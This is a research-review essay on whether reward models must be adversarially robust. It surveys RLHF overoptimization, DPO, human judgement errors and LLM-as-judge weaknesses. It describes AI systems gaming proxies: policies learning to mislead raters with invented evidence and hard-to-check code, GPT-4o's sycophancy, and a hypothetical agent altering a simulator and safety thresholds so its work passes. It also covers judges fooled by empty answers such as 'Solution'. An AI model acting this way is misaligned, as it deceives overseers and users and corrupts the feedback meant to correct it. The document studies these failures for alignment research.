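Research on Go gives some support to both sides. The website for FAR.AI's attacks, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy, and suggests that a working defence might build on this, which is encouraging for developers who plan to correct exploits as they appear. But *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the defended programs still lost to new attacks. The attacker in Go, however, could train for as long as it needed against a program that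 had stopped learning, whereas developers who use fresh feedback can pause the policy's training while they update the reward model.

Gleave doubted that developers would pause often enough to collect fresh judgements. Doing so is slow and inconvenient, and he observed that they seemed to do it as little as possible. He expected the shortage to become serious once training had to teach a model abilities beyond those of the people whose text it had learned from, because that would take many more steps of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt wasn't convinced that it would take that many. He argued that predicting human writing well may require a model to be smarter than the writers, in which case a modest amount of RLHF could bring out superhuman abilities that the model already has.

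### Does a temporary exploit do lasting harm?

Greenblatt also asked why exploiting the reward model would be dangerous. A policy that writes high-scoring nonsense is useless, and its developers will probably notice. A model doesn't have to be clever to do this, so he expected the problem to appear early. He also expected companies to have good commercial reasons to solve it.

Gleave was more concerned about what the policy might learn before anyone corrected it. If training rewards harmful behaviour even for a while, it may strengthen some part of the network that works against the developers' interests. Once people notice the behaviour and penalize it, their feedback might remove that part or might make it better at fooling the training process. He agreed that the reward model only had to be accurate in the region the policy was likely to explore, but thought existing reward models were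 not accurate enough even there.

In later experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a policy trained only to game programming tests also became more sycophantic, which is some evidence that exploits can spread. But they had trained it to exploit the reward model while evading a detector, which encourages exploits much more strongly than ordinary training does. The result doesn't settle how much harm a brief, unintended exploit does, or whether corrected feedback would undo that harm.

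The two resumed the argument in comments on a 2023 post about the Go attacks, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues). By then Gleave mostly accepted that, for ordinary RLHF with fresh feedback, poor robustness is a problem of sample efficiency. He wrote that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to another, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He still thought a reward model might do lasting damage, but this was no longer central to his case.

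He was now more worried about tasks where good feedback is scarce. RLHF may work well mainly on tasks that the language model already understands, and commercial pressure could push developers to train on the other tasks with less reliable proxies. If answers are too complex for people to judge, people can't correct the reward model either. Gleave suggested that a model of human judgement might learn to answer "I don't know" when given an input designed to fool it, so that AI-assisted oversight could deal with those cases. This would probably be easier than full robustness, but the model would still have to detect adversarial examples, a problem that remained unsolved.

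### Planning for faults

Gleave thought that robustness was largely intractable, and was most interested in systems that don't need it. He and his FAR.AI colleagues called this approach fault-tolerant alignment, and compared it to a practice in computer security. Programmers try to fix vulnerabilities in their software, but also limit each program's privileges so that an attacker who breaks into one can't do much damage. Some core parts must still be trustworthy, but securing a few small parts is easier than securing everything. The researchers preferred this direction partly because few people were working on it.

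The proposals depend on what the helper is for. If a helper only inspects the main system and provides no training signal, developers can keep the two separate so that the main system can't query the helper and learn to fool it. They can also use several kinds of helper, such as adversarial tests and tools for examining a network's internals, and treat a warning from any one of them as a reason to stop. The main system may still fool them all, because an input that fools one model often fools others, and a capable system might combine several attacks.

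A reward model can't be isolated in this way, because the policy trains on its scores. The researchers therefore looked for ways to optimize less strongly against it. A policy could first learn to imitate people and then be optimized only a little, as in RLHF with a KL penalty. Best-of-*n* sampling also optimizes only lightly, but generating so many answers takes a lot of compute, so they suggested training a model to imitate its results.

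Gleave's most distinctive proposal, which he described in more detail in the discussion with Greenblatt, was to undo the training that an exploit has affected:

1. Save a checkpoint of the policy, then train it for a while against the current reward model.
2. Ask people to judge the new policy's answers, and refit the reward model to their judgements.
3. Return the policy to the checkpoint and repeat the training with the new reward model.
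4. Move on to the next checkpoint once people approve of the results.

With ordinary repeated feedback, developers keep the policy that found the exploit and try to correct it, but here they discard that policy. If people catch the exploit, no trace of the reward for it remains in the next policy's weights. The reward model doesn't have to resist every exploit the first time, as long as the same exploit doesn't keep working. Developers could also compare the policies from successive attempts, since a large difference between them would suggest a possible exploit.

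However, Gleave expected his method to need far more human feedback than ordinary RLHF. If four in five attempts ended in an exploit, for example, each stretch of training would take five attempts on average, with new human judgements every time. He suggested using the slowdown to measure how much a lack of robustness matters. His method also does nothing about exploits that people fail to notice.

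### Training without a reward model

Another reason Greenblatt doubted that reward models must be robust was that developers may not need them. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had just introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thought DPO should remove FAR.AI's concern about ordinary RLHF, but not about methods in which AI systems help oversee other AI systems.

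DPO starts from the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and so cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B becomes

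$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_A-h_B)}}, \qquad h_y = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Training adjusts the policy's weights until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and an answer's implied score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability.

Gleave replied that reward hacking had probably become implicit rather than disappeared, since DPO comes from the same objective as RLHF. The formula suggests how this could happen. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy that has doubled A's probability and halved B's predicts only a 53% preference for A. To predict 95%, it must raise the ratio of A's probability to B's by a factor of about six trillion. It can do this while making both answers less likely, as long as B's probability falls much further. The lost probability then goes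 to answers that no one has compared.

Gleave suggested testing the idea with the methods that Gao and colleagues had used on reward models. Rafailov and other researchers did such a study in 2024, using DPO and two similar methods to train language models to write summaries. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the quality of the summaries rose and then fell, much as in RLHF, and the decline often began during the first pass through the data. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a separate reward model.

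Basic DPO learns from comparisons collected before training, so it also lacks the fresh feedback that Greenblatt's main argument depends on. Developers can get fresh feedback by collecting new comparisons from the latest policy and training again, but they then face the same question about how much they need.

### Values instead of grades

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a more radical objection in three connected posts in 2022. He considered designs in which an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" evaluates them, and the actor is motivated only to find the plan with the highest grade. He argued that nobody will make a grader robust enough for such a design, and that researchers shouldn't try to.

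Turner's argument begins with the optimizer's curse: the option that looks best tends to be one whose value has been overestimated. Suppose a grader's errors are normally distributed and all the plans are equally good. The top-rated of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top-rated of a million by about 4.9. Turner was concerned about much larger errors. Among all the plans a superintelligent actor could consider, some would manipulate the grader. If the grader were a group of people with 5,000 years to work out how many diamonds a plan would produce, some sequence of actions might impair their thinking and make them report an enormous number.

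Turner pointed out that human values are complicated, but a grader for a goal as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers would also fail against a superintelligent actor that could choose from a vast range of real-world plans. He concluded that the difficulty comes from the design, in which one part of the system works to deceive another. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

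To describe the alternative, he imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about her evaluation of his behaviour or about working hard. At first the results would look the same. But suppose she is attracted to the gym teacher, and without realizing it gives higher ratings to plans that involve him. A boy who cares only about her ratings will start spending time near the gym teacher, and as he gets smarter he will find stranger ways to raise them. A boy who values hard work has no reason to do this, because fooling his mother, or himself, doesn't get any work done.

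In the last of the posts, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (Turner, 2022), he described values as many small influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who likes sweets may reach for one when they see it, plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If one of these habits disappeared, the person would still like sweets. Values like these guide a search for plans, but the search doesn't aim to maximize their output, so they don't have to produce sensible evaluations of every conceivable plan. An agent that can think about its own thinking will also avoid plans likely to deceive it. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that tricking itself into seeing diamonds everywhere won't produce any.

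Turner was writing about the goals of a trained agent, and explicitly set aside the use of grades during training. The reward model in RLHF changes the policy's weights, but doesn't necessarily give the policy the goal of getting a high score. His argument therefore counts against building an AI that plans by searching for whatever a learned model of human values rates highest. It applies less to the overoptimization that researchers have measured, which can occur even if the policy doesn't aim for a high score.

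### How do agents get the right values?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that tricking the grader is a serious risk, but argued that Turner had compared the difficulties of one design with the successful outcome of the other. The mother might end up with a son who values difficult tasks and takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Developers who want an AI to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing a picture of diamonds and so give it the wrong value, which a powerful agent would then pursue very effectively.

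Shah also thought that Turner underestimated graders. In Shah's view, a grader only has to be right about whatever the actor can exploit. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject plans that would make the actor smarter without also improving the grader. Another commenter similarly suggested that Turner's real objection was to simple graders that are never updated and must evaluate an enormous range of plans.

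Turner replied that values can be imperfect without causing disaster, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a system that searches for the highest grade. He accepted that developers might have to reward an agent very carefully in the situations it encounters, until it can guide its own training. But he considered this far easier than making a grader that is right about every plan the agent might imagine. His position is close to Greenblatt's, since both require accurate feedback on what the policy does during training, but not a reward model that can withstand an unlimited search. Shah's picture example shows what can go wrong if that feedback is inaccurate.

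An agent with good values can also fool itself by accident. One commenter imagined the hard-working boy reading about neurosurgery and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner agreed that such mistakes could happen, but thought an agent trying to avoid them would make them much less often than one that gained from finding them.

The most direct objection to Turner's distinction is that an intelligent agent may not keep its values in the form he described. A reader of the third post imagined the boy moving to a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes and his lessons are recorded videos. Habits learned at school would be little use there. To keep working hard, he would have to notice that the purpose of his habits was hard work, make that an explicit goal and plan around the new distractions. The reader expected an advanced AI to do the same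 with all its values and eventually combine them into a single function to maximize. That function might differ greatly from what its developers intended, which would bring back the problem of overoptimizing a flawed target.

Another reader answered that the boy's existing values would have to prompt him to adopt the goal and keep it in mind, so those values would still be in control. The reader also doubted that many children who learn not to kill and to be good friends abandon those values when they grow up and study moral philosophy. That is some reassurance about people, but an advanced AI, unlike people, might be able to rewrite its own mind.

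The disagreement matters less for systems that don't plan by searching for high grades. In *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust? Why?* (2023), a discussion that drew on Turner's posts, one participant argued that a language model has no separate planner of this kind, so its developers need robustness mainly because the public can send it adversarial prompts. But the participant couldn't think of a reinforcement learning agent that might scale to strong general AI without searching.

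## What if the human judgements are wrong?

Fresh feedback, saved checkpoints, direct training on comparisons, and adversarial training with human labels all depend on people recognizing bad answers. If raters mistake a bad answer for a good one, each of these methods will train the policy to write more answers like it.

Let $I(x)$ be the value of an output by the standard of what people intend, $H(x)$ the value that human raters give it, and $R(x)$ the reward model's score. The total error then has two parts:

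$$I(x) - R(x) \;=\; \underbrace{I(x) - H(x)}_{\text{judgement error}} \;+\; \underbrace{H(x) - R(x)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

Making a reward model more robust reduces the model error but not the judgement error, because the reward model learns what is good only from the raters' choices.

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a policy can give one of three answers. Answer A is accurate and clear, B is vague, and C is false but confident, with invented references.

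| Answer | Intent | Raters | Judgement error | Perfectly robust proxy | Flawed proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | −8 | 9 | 6 |

The perfectly robust proxy gives every answer the same score as the raters, so it picks C, which is 7 points worse than A. No adversarial test against the raters' scores would find anything wrong with it. The flawed proxy scores C 3 points lower than the raters do, so it happens to pick the best answer. Correcting that flaw would make the result worse. Developers can't rely on two errors cancelling out like this, but the example shows that reducing a model's error doesn't always bring a policy closer to what people want.

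More raters would help if they made different mistakes, which would tend to average out, but not when the same confident tone convinces nearly everyone. The earlier guarantee, that the chosen output is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best, still holds if $\epsilon$ covers both kinds of error, but here that would make $\epsilon$ equal to 8.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a case outside language models. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. After several months, engineers found that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool had learned the bias in Amazon's past decisions, and a more robust model of those decisions would presumably have learned it too.

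Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's scores as the truth in their experiments, which sets judgement error to zero by definition. They described the mismatch between labels and people's actual intent as an additional source of overoptimization, and called its absence the main limitation of their work. With real raters, a policy could get worse at doing what people intend even while its gold reward was still rising.

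### Fooling the raters

Judgement error appeared in the early experiments on learning from human preferences. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. As *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains, the evaluator saw the scene from one angle and couldn't tell the difference. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth and so gave the reward model better judgements to learn from.

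Such lines are harder to add to a long argument or a computer program. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training leads models to fool people on two such tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a Python program. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

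They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to general preferences from the Chatbot Arena website and one fitted to people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task. They didn't have enough human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model, so after watching how raters worked, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

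| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific evaluations | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong on more than about half the questions, which is worse than chance.

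These results are hard to explain by model error alone. If the policies had only exploited quirks of their reward models, people would have had no reason to approve of the answers more often. But approval rose without a rise in correctness, as one would expect if the policies had learned to exploit weaknesses that the raters and the rewards shared. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

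The raters put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs than the original model's, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained models' outputs had become harder to judge. When answering questions, the models invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage and contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on testing, and the programs often passed every test the raters wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but was easier to recognize as wrong.

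The rewarded tests were also a good proxy by the usual standard of predicting human judgements. The correlation between passing the two simple tests and a rater's verdict was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between true correctness and a rater's verdict.

Wen and colleagues didn't test whether raters with more time or expertise would have been harder to fool. But they point out that developers often collect feedback from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each judgement. A developer who spot-checks a few answers may be fooled in the same way.

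Monitoring, the other remedy for proxy gaming in the 2021 agenda, didn't help here either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. This kind of probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model trained to sabotage its code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

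### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a version of this problem affected ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began returning to the previous version on Monday.

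Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' reactions over the experts' impressions, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to reveal that people were rewarding the wrong thing, because the trial and the new reward signal both recorded whether people liked what they had just read.

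In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up may accurately record how a user feels on reading an answer and still be a poor guide to whether the answer served them well.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the effect of the users' ratings is hard to separate from the rest. In what it described as an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The balance between signals may therefore have mattered as much as the users' ratings.

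Later studies of flattery also suggest that how much people like it depends on the setting. Annotators in the 2025 study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose flattering answers only about half the time, but they were comparing answers to other people's prompts, and flattery may work better on the person it is aimed at. In 2026, Beigi and colleagues found that training on an ordinary reward model nearly doubled how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. Researchers can measure that kind of sycophancy because they know the correct answer, but it is harder to say how much encouragement someone should get for a business plan.

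### Leaving something out

Raters also go wrong when they overlook something they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that omit part of what people value. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute can mean reducing another. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes.

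There is a proof that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute the proxy rewards, and get a higher score, so the state would not have been final.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

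| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy score | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the optimizer raises total value, because the system had neglected revenue and engagement. After the second row, total value falls while the proxy keeps rising, much as in the overoptimization curves, even though this proxy measures revenue and engagement perfectly.

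In this example the minimum of zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the damage has no limit. If extreme states of the world are always either impossible or undesirable, and an ignored attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push total value below any given level. This holds whichever attributes the designers include and whatever algorithm they use.

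The result describes where optimization ends up, and a training run may stop much earlier. It also assumes that sacrificing an ignored attribute always frees resources for the others. This isn't always true for a language model, since being right is sometimes the easiest way to convince a rater. Being right and convincing the rater diverge when a question is too hard for the policy to answer correctly but it can still answer persuasively.

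People can also do damage by weighing things wrongly, even if they overlook nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can cause severe misalignment if it gives even a small reward for something that is only useful as a step towards a goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes the agent away from any reward for the next thousand steps, which averages about 0.1 points per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 points for every step spent at the intermediate stage, the best policy is to stay there and never reach the goal, because the small error is repeated at every step. (Apart from the ratio of 100 to 5, the numbers are invented.)

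### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

If raters' stated preferences contain errors, an AI can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

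Consider the rater who preferred the false answer about medicines. Here are four explanations:

- The rater wants accurate answers, but confident writing is misleading.
- The rater wants confident writing and chose correctly.
- The rater wants nothing in particular and picks such answers mechanically.
- The rater wants to avoid confident writing, and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.

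The last two are absurd, but all four predict the same choice. We could also extend each one to fit every other choice the rater makes, so more comparisons wouldn't show which is right. In general, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this preference makes the problem worse if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The sensible account takes a long program because it has to describe both a person's values and their biases, while the account with a mechanical chooser needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Every sensible account also has a counterpart of almost the same length that reverses both the values and the planner,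 so that the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn them from observation alone. Part of the argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language to measure simplicity, and the paper notes that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The proof that any reward function can fit any behaviour doesn't depend on this choice.

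It may still be possible to learn what people want despite this result. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that this means they already share some normative assumptions. Researchers routinely use these assumptions. For example, the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and the study treats their verdict as correct when it conflicts with that of a rater who had three minutes. Hardly anyone would object, but nothing in the behaviour of the groups or the raters proves that the slower judgement is the one that expresses what people want.

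### How much must a safe objective contain?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is about proxies that leave out an attribute entirely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about people's preferences any objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. Their main theorem, published in March 2026, has these conditions:

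- The objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, and the designers fix it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent is capable enough to find the policy with the highest expected score.
- Knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about how good any other outcome is, or about which outcomes are achievable.

The theorem sets a demanding requirement when two further conditions hold. The first is that maximizing an arbitrary objective leads to nearly worthless outcomes, far worse than those of an agent that acts at random. The second is that any particular outcome is unlikely to be achievable, so the objective has to identify many acceptable outcomes instead of just one.

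Let $v$ be the lowest acceptable average value, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Let $q$ be roughly the value that results from maximizing an arbitrary objective, plus a small allowance for variation. Let $p$ be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is likeliest to be achievable. To keep the average value at $v$ or above, the objective must contain at least

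$$\frac{1}{p}\left[\,v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\,\right]$$

bits of information about what the designers want. The bracket grows with the difficulty of identifying one acceptable outcome, and $1/p$ is roughly the number of alternatives the agent needs in case some are out of reach.

Making a reward model more robust doesn't remove the need for accurate human judgements. If the model learns only from raters' choices, no training method can add information about intent that those choices don't contain.

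Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility company's coding agent whose objective rewards few power cuts and good results in a simulator. Most power cuts happen when protective equipment shuts down because a sensor reading is too high. The agent raises the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would have been much safer, because it would have been unlikely to get a change accepted. Designers can rule out each failure once they think of it, but they may not be able to list them all in advance.

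If $v$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits. One comparison provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent, including all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. For the bracket alone to reach one terabyte with $v$ at 0.5, $q$ would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

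Such tiny values make sense only if an outcome is a complete record of events and people's preferences don't generalize from one record to another. But preferences do generalize, and someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues proved a second version of the theorem that sorts outcomes into groups whose members are equally good. They argued that a group may be no easier to achieve than a single outcome, which would leave $1/p$ just as large. This seems doubtful for broad groups. A competent agent could keep the power on in most circumstances, so $p$ would be close to 1 for the group of outcomes where the power stays on. The second theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one group doesn't help predict the value of any other, whereas reward models are useful largely because they generalize.

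The theorem also doesn't cover objectives that designers keep updating, an approach the researchers suggest as a possible solution. It doesn't cover models that stop learning before release and no longer explicitly maximize anything, as is typical of deployed language models. Marklund and colleagues left open when such a model is safe. They also proved that, under mild conditions, even a small amount of information can make an objective useful if the agent pursues it weakly enough. Designers can't learn from the proof how weak that is, so they face the same problem as when choosing a KL budget.

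The theorem is therefore a warning about highly capable agents that pursue fixed goals in the world, and gives little reason to expect catastrophe from something like the GPT-4o update. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) helps distinguish catastrophe from lesser harm. It compares an agent's performance with the value if nobody deploys the agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In one toy example, these values are 7.8 and 0. An agent that achieves 6 has done harm, but has undone only 23% of the difference. One that achieves 0.5 has undone 94%, nearly everything that earlier human effort had gained. Flattery that annoys or misleads many users is harmful, but much closer to the first case.

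### What counts as an error?

These results lead to a conceptual objection to treating proxy gaming as a robustness problem. Robustness means keeping errors small, and errors have to be measured against some reference. If the reference is the raters' judgement, the high score for the false answer about medicines isn't an error, and a robust reward model should keep it. If the reference is what people intend, someone has to know what that is before testing or training for robustness. The research therefore assumes an answer to the question that made the objective hard to specify.

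Image research could mostly ignore this question, because everyone agrees that a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. For reward models, human judgements affect every step of adversarial training. If an attacker produces the false answer about medicines and raters prefer it to the accurate one, the developers will either discard it as a failed attack or add it to the data as an example of a good answer. More rounds of training would reinforce the reward model's mistake. A similar problem may affect the results of Adv-RM, where annotators failed to confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the largest reward model. Some of those answers may have been good, and others may have been bad answers that fooled the annotators as well as the reward model.

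But the objection doesn't apply equally to every error. Nobody who asks for a story about a girl and her dog wants fragments of code in several languages, and a reward model that scores those fragments above a real story is wrong by any plausible standard. Researchers can fix many such errors without a complete account of what people want. The objection matters most for answers that seem good to the people who judge them.

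One reply is that the 2021 agenda assigned this job to value learning and value clarification, not to robustness. This succeeds as a defence of the agenda, which recommended robust reward functions as a remedy for one of several problems. The objection is more damaging to the later claim that a robust proxy for human values would be safe to optimize. But robustness still depends on value learning. Researchers need correct labels to make a reward model robust where people are easily fooled, so they can't finish that work until value learning has made progress. Value learning needs a reference too, because a model meant to learn people's values without their biases has to tell the two apart, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from behaviour alone.

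A more practical reply is that people can judge better with help. Gao and colleagues described RLHF as a first step towards recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI systems to help them evaluate other systems' work, then use those systems to help evaluate harder work. They saw it as a way to reduce the mismatch between labels and intent, though with some theoretical limitations. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of help, including breaking a task into parts, generating tests for a program, having a model criticize an answer, and having two models debate.

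This reply is strongest when people would recognize the mistake if they had more time, skill or information. The white lines in the robot's scene were a simple form of assistance that worked. Wen and colleagues' results from training models on true correctness also suggest that better judgements would solve much of the problem. However, those judgements came from answer keys, and Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that most research on assisted evaluation hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. The assistants can also have exploitable flaws, which is why the FAR.AI researchers rated this approach as high-risk. Assistance may replace some of the raters' mistakes with mistakes that the raters and their assistants share.

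Designers could also build a system that treats its stated objective as one piece of evidence about what is good, an approach Rudner and Toner describe called inverse reward design. In experiments, this has made systems more cautious in unfamiliar situations and more likely to accept correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people could keep gaining value from an incomplete proxy by updating it regularly, as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. At each update, though, people have to know which attributes currently matter most to them, and if they have been misled about that, the update will be misleading too.

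Neither assistance nor caution is enough to determine what a person wants when their own judgements conflict. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan may want encouragement that evening and wish a year later that the chatbot had been blunt. An assistant could point out the flattery and predict the regret, and many people would then prefer the blunt answer. Some would still choose encouragement, and the developers would have to decide whether to count that choice as a mistake.

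## Does the framing fit the proxies that models game today?

Developers can depend less on people's opinions by training models on work that a computer can check. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with an answer key, or run code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For questions without a single right answer, such as many medical ones, developers often have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. The 2021 agenda was about neural networks that score outcomes. Only some of the newer graders are neural networks, but all are proxies, and models have gamed every type.

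These graders can fail in three ways. A language model judge can give the wrong verdict on an answer. A set of tests can correctly check everything it covers and still miss a fault elsewhere. And a model that can run programs may be able to change its score without improving its work. NIST, the US standards agency, asks for scoring functions that capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming, but a grader may meet only one of these requirements.

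| Failure | Example | Does "adversarially robust" have a clear meaning? | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge makes a mistake | It accepts the word "Solution" as a correct answer | Yes: no response should get a verdict that contradicts the judge's instructions | Retrain the judge on responses that fool it |
| The criteria are incomplete | A program passes every test but fails on other inputs | Only if someone has settled what counts as correct | Add tests or criteria |
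| The model tampers with the scoring | An agent changes the recorded test results | Not in the usual sense, because the grader may be perfectly accurate | Keep the scoring out of the model's reach |

### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers use language models as judges even where an answer key exists, because fixed rules often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on VerifyBench, a test of answer checkers, a rule-based program gave the right verdict 67% of the time and GPT-4o 94%. The judge is given the question, the reference answer and the response being graded, and replies yes or no.

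Zhao and colleagues found the weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, kept accepting them.

The researchers then gave ten responses of this kind, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them and how well it agreed with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

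| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, on average | Worst combination of response and question set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 extra examples | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

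The large Qwen model agreed closely with people about ordinary answers but still accepted two thirds of the empty ones. The 2021 agenda predicted this pattern for learned rewards, and the analogy with adversarial examples works well here. Unlike the reward model that Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited with a similar sentence, this judge had the reference answer and still marked a response containing no answer as a match. That is a mistake by the judge's own standard, so correcting it doesn't require a theory of human values.

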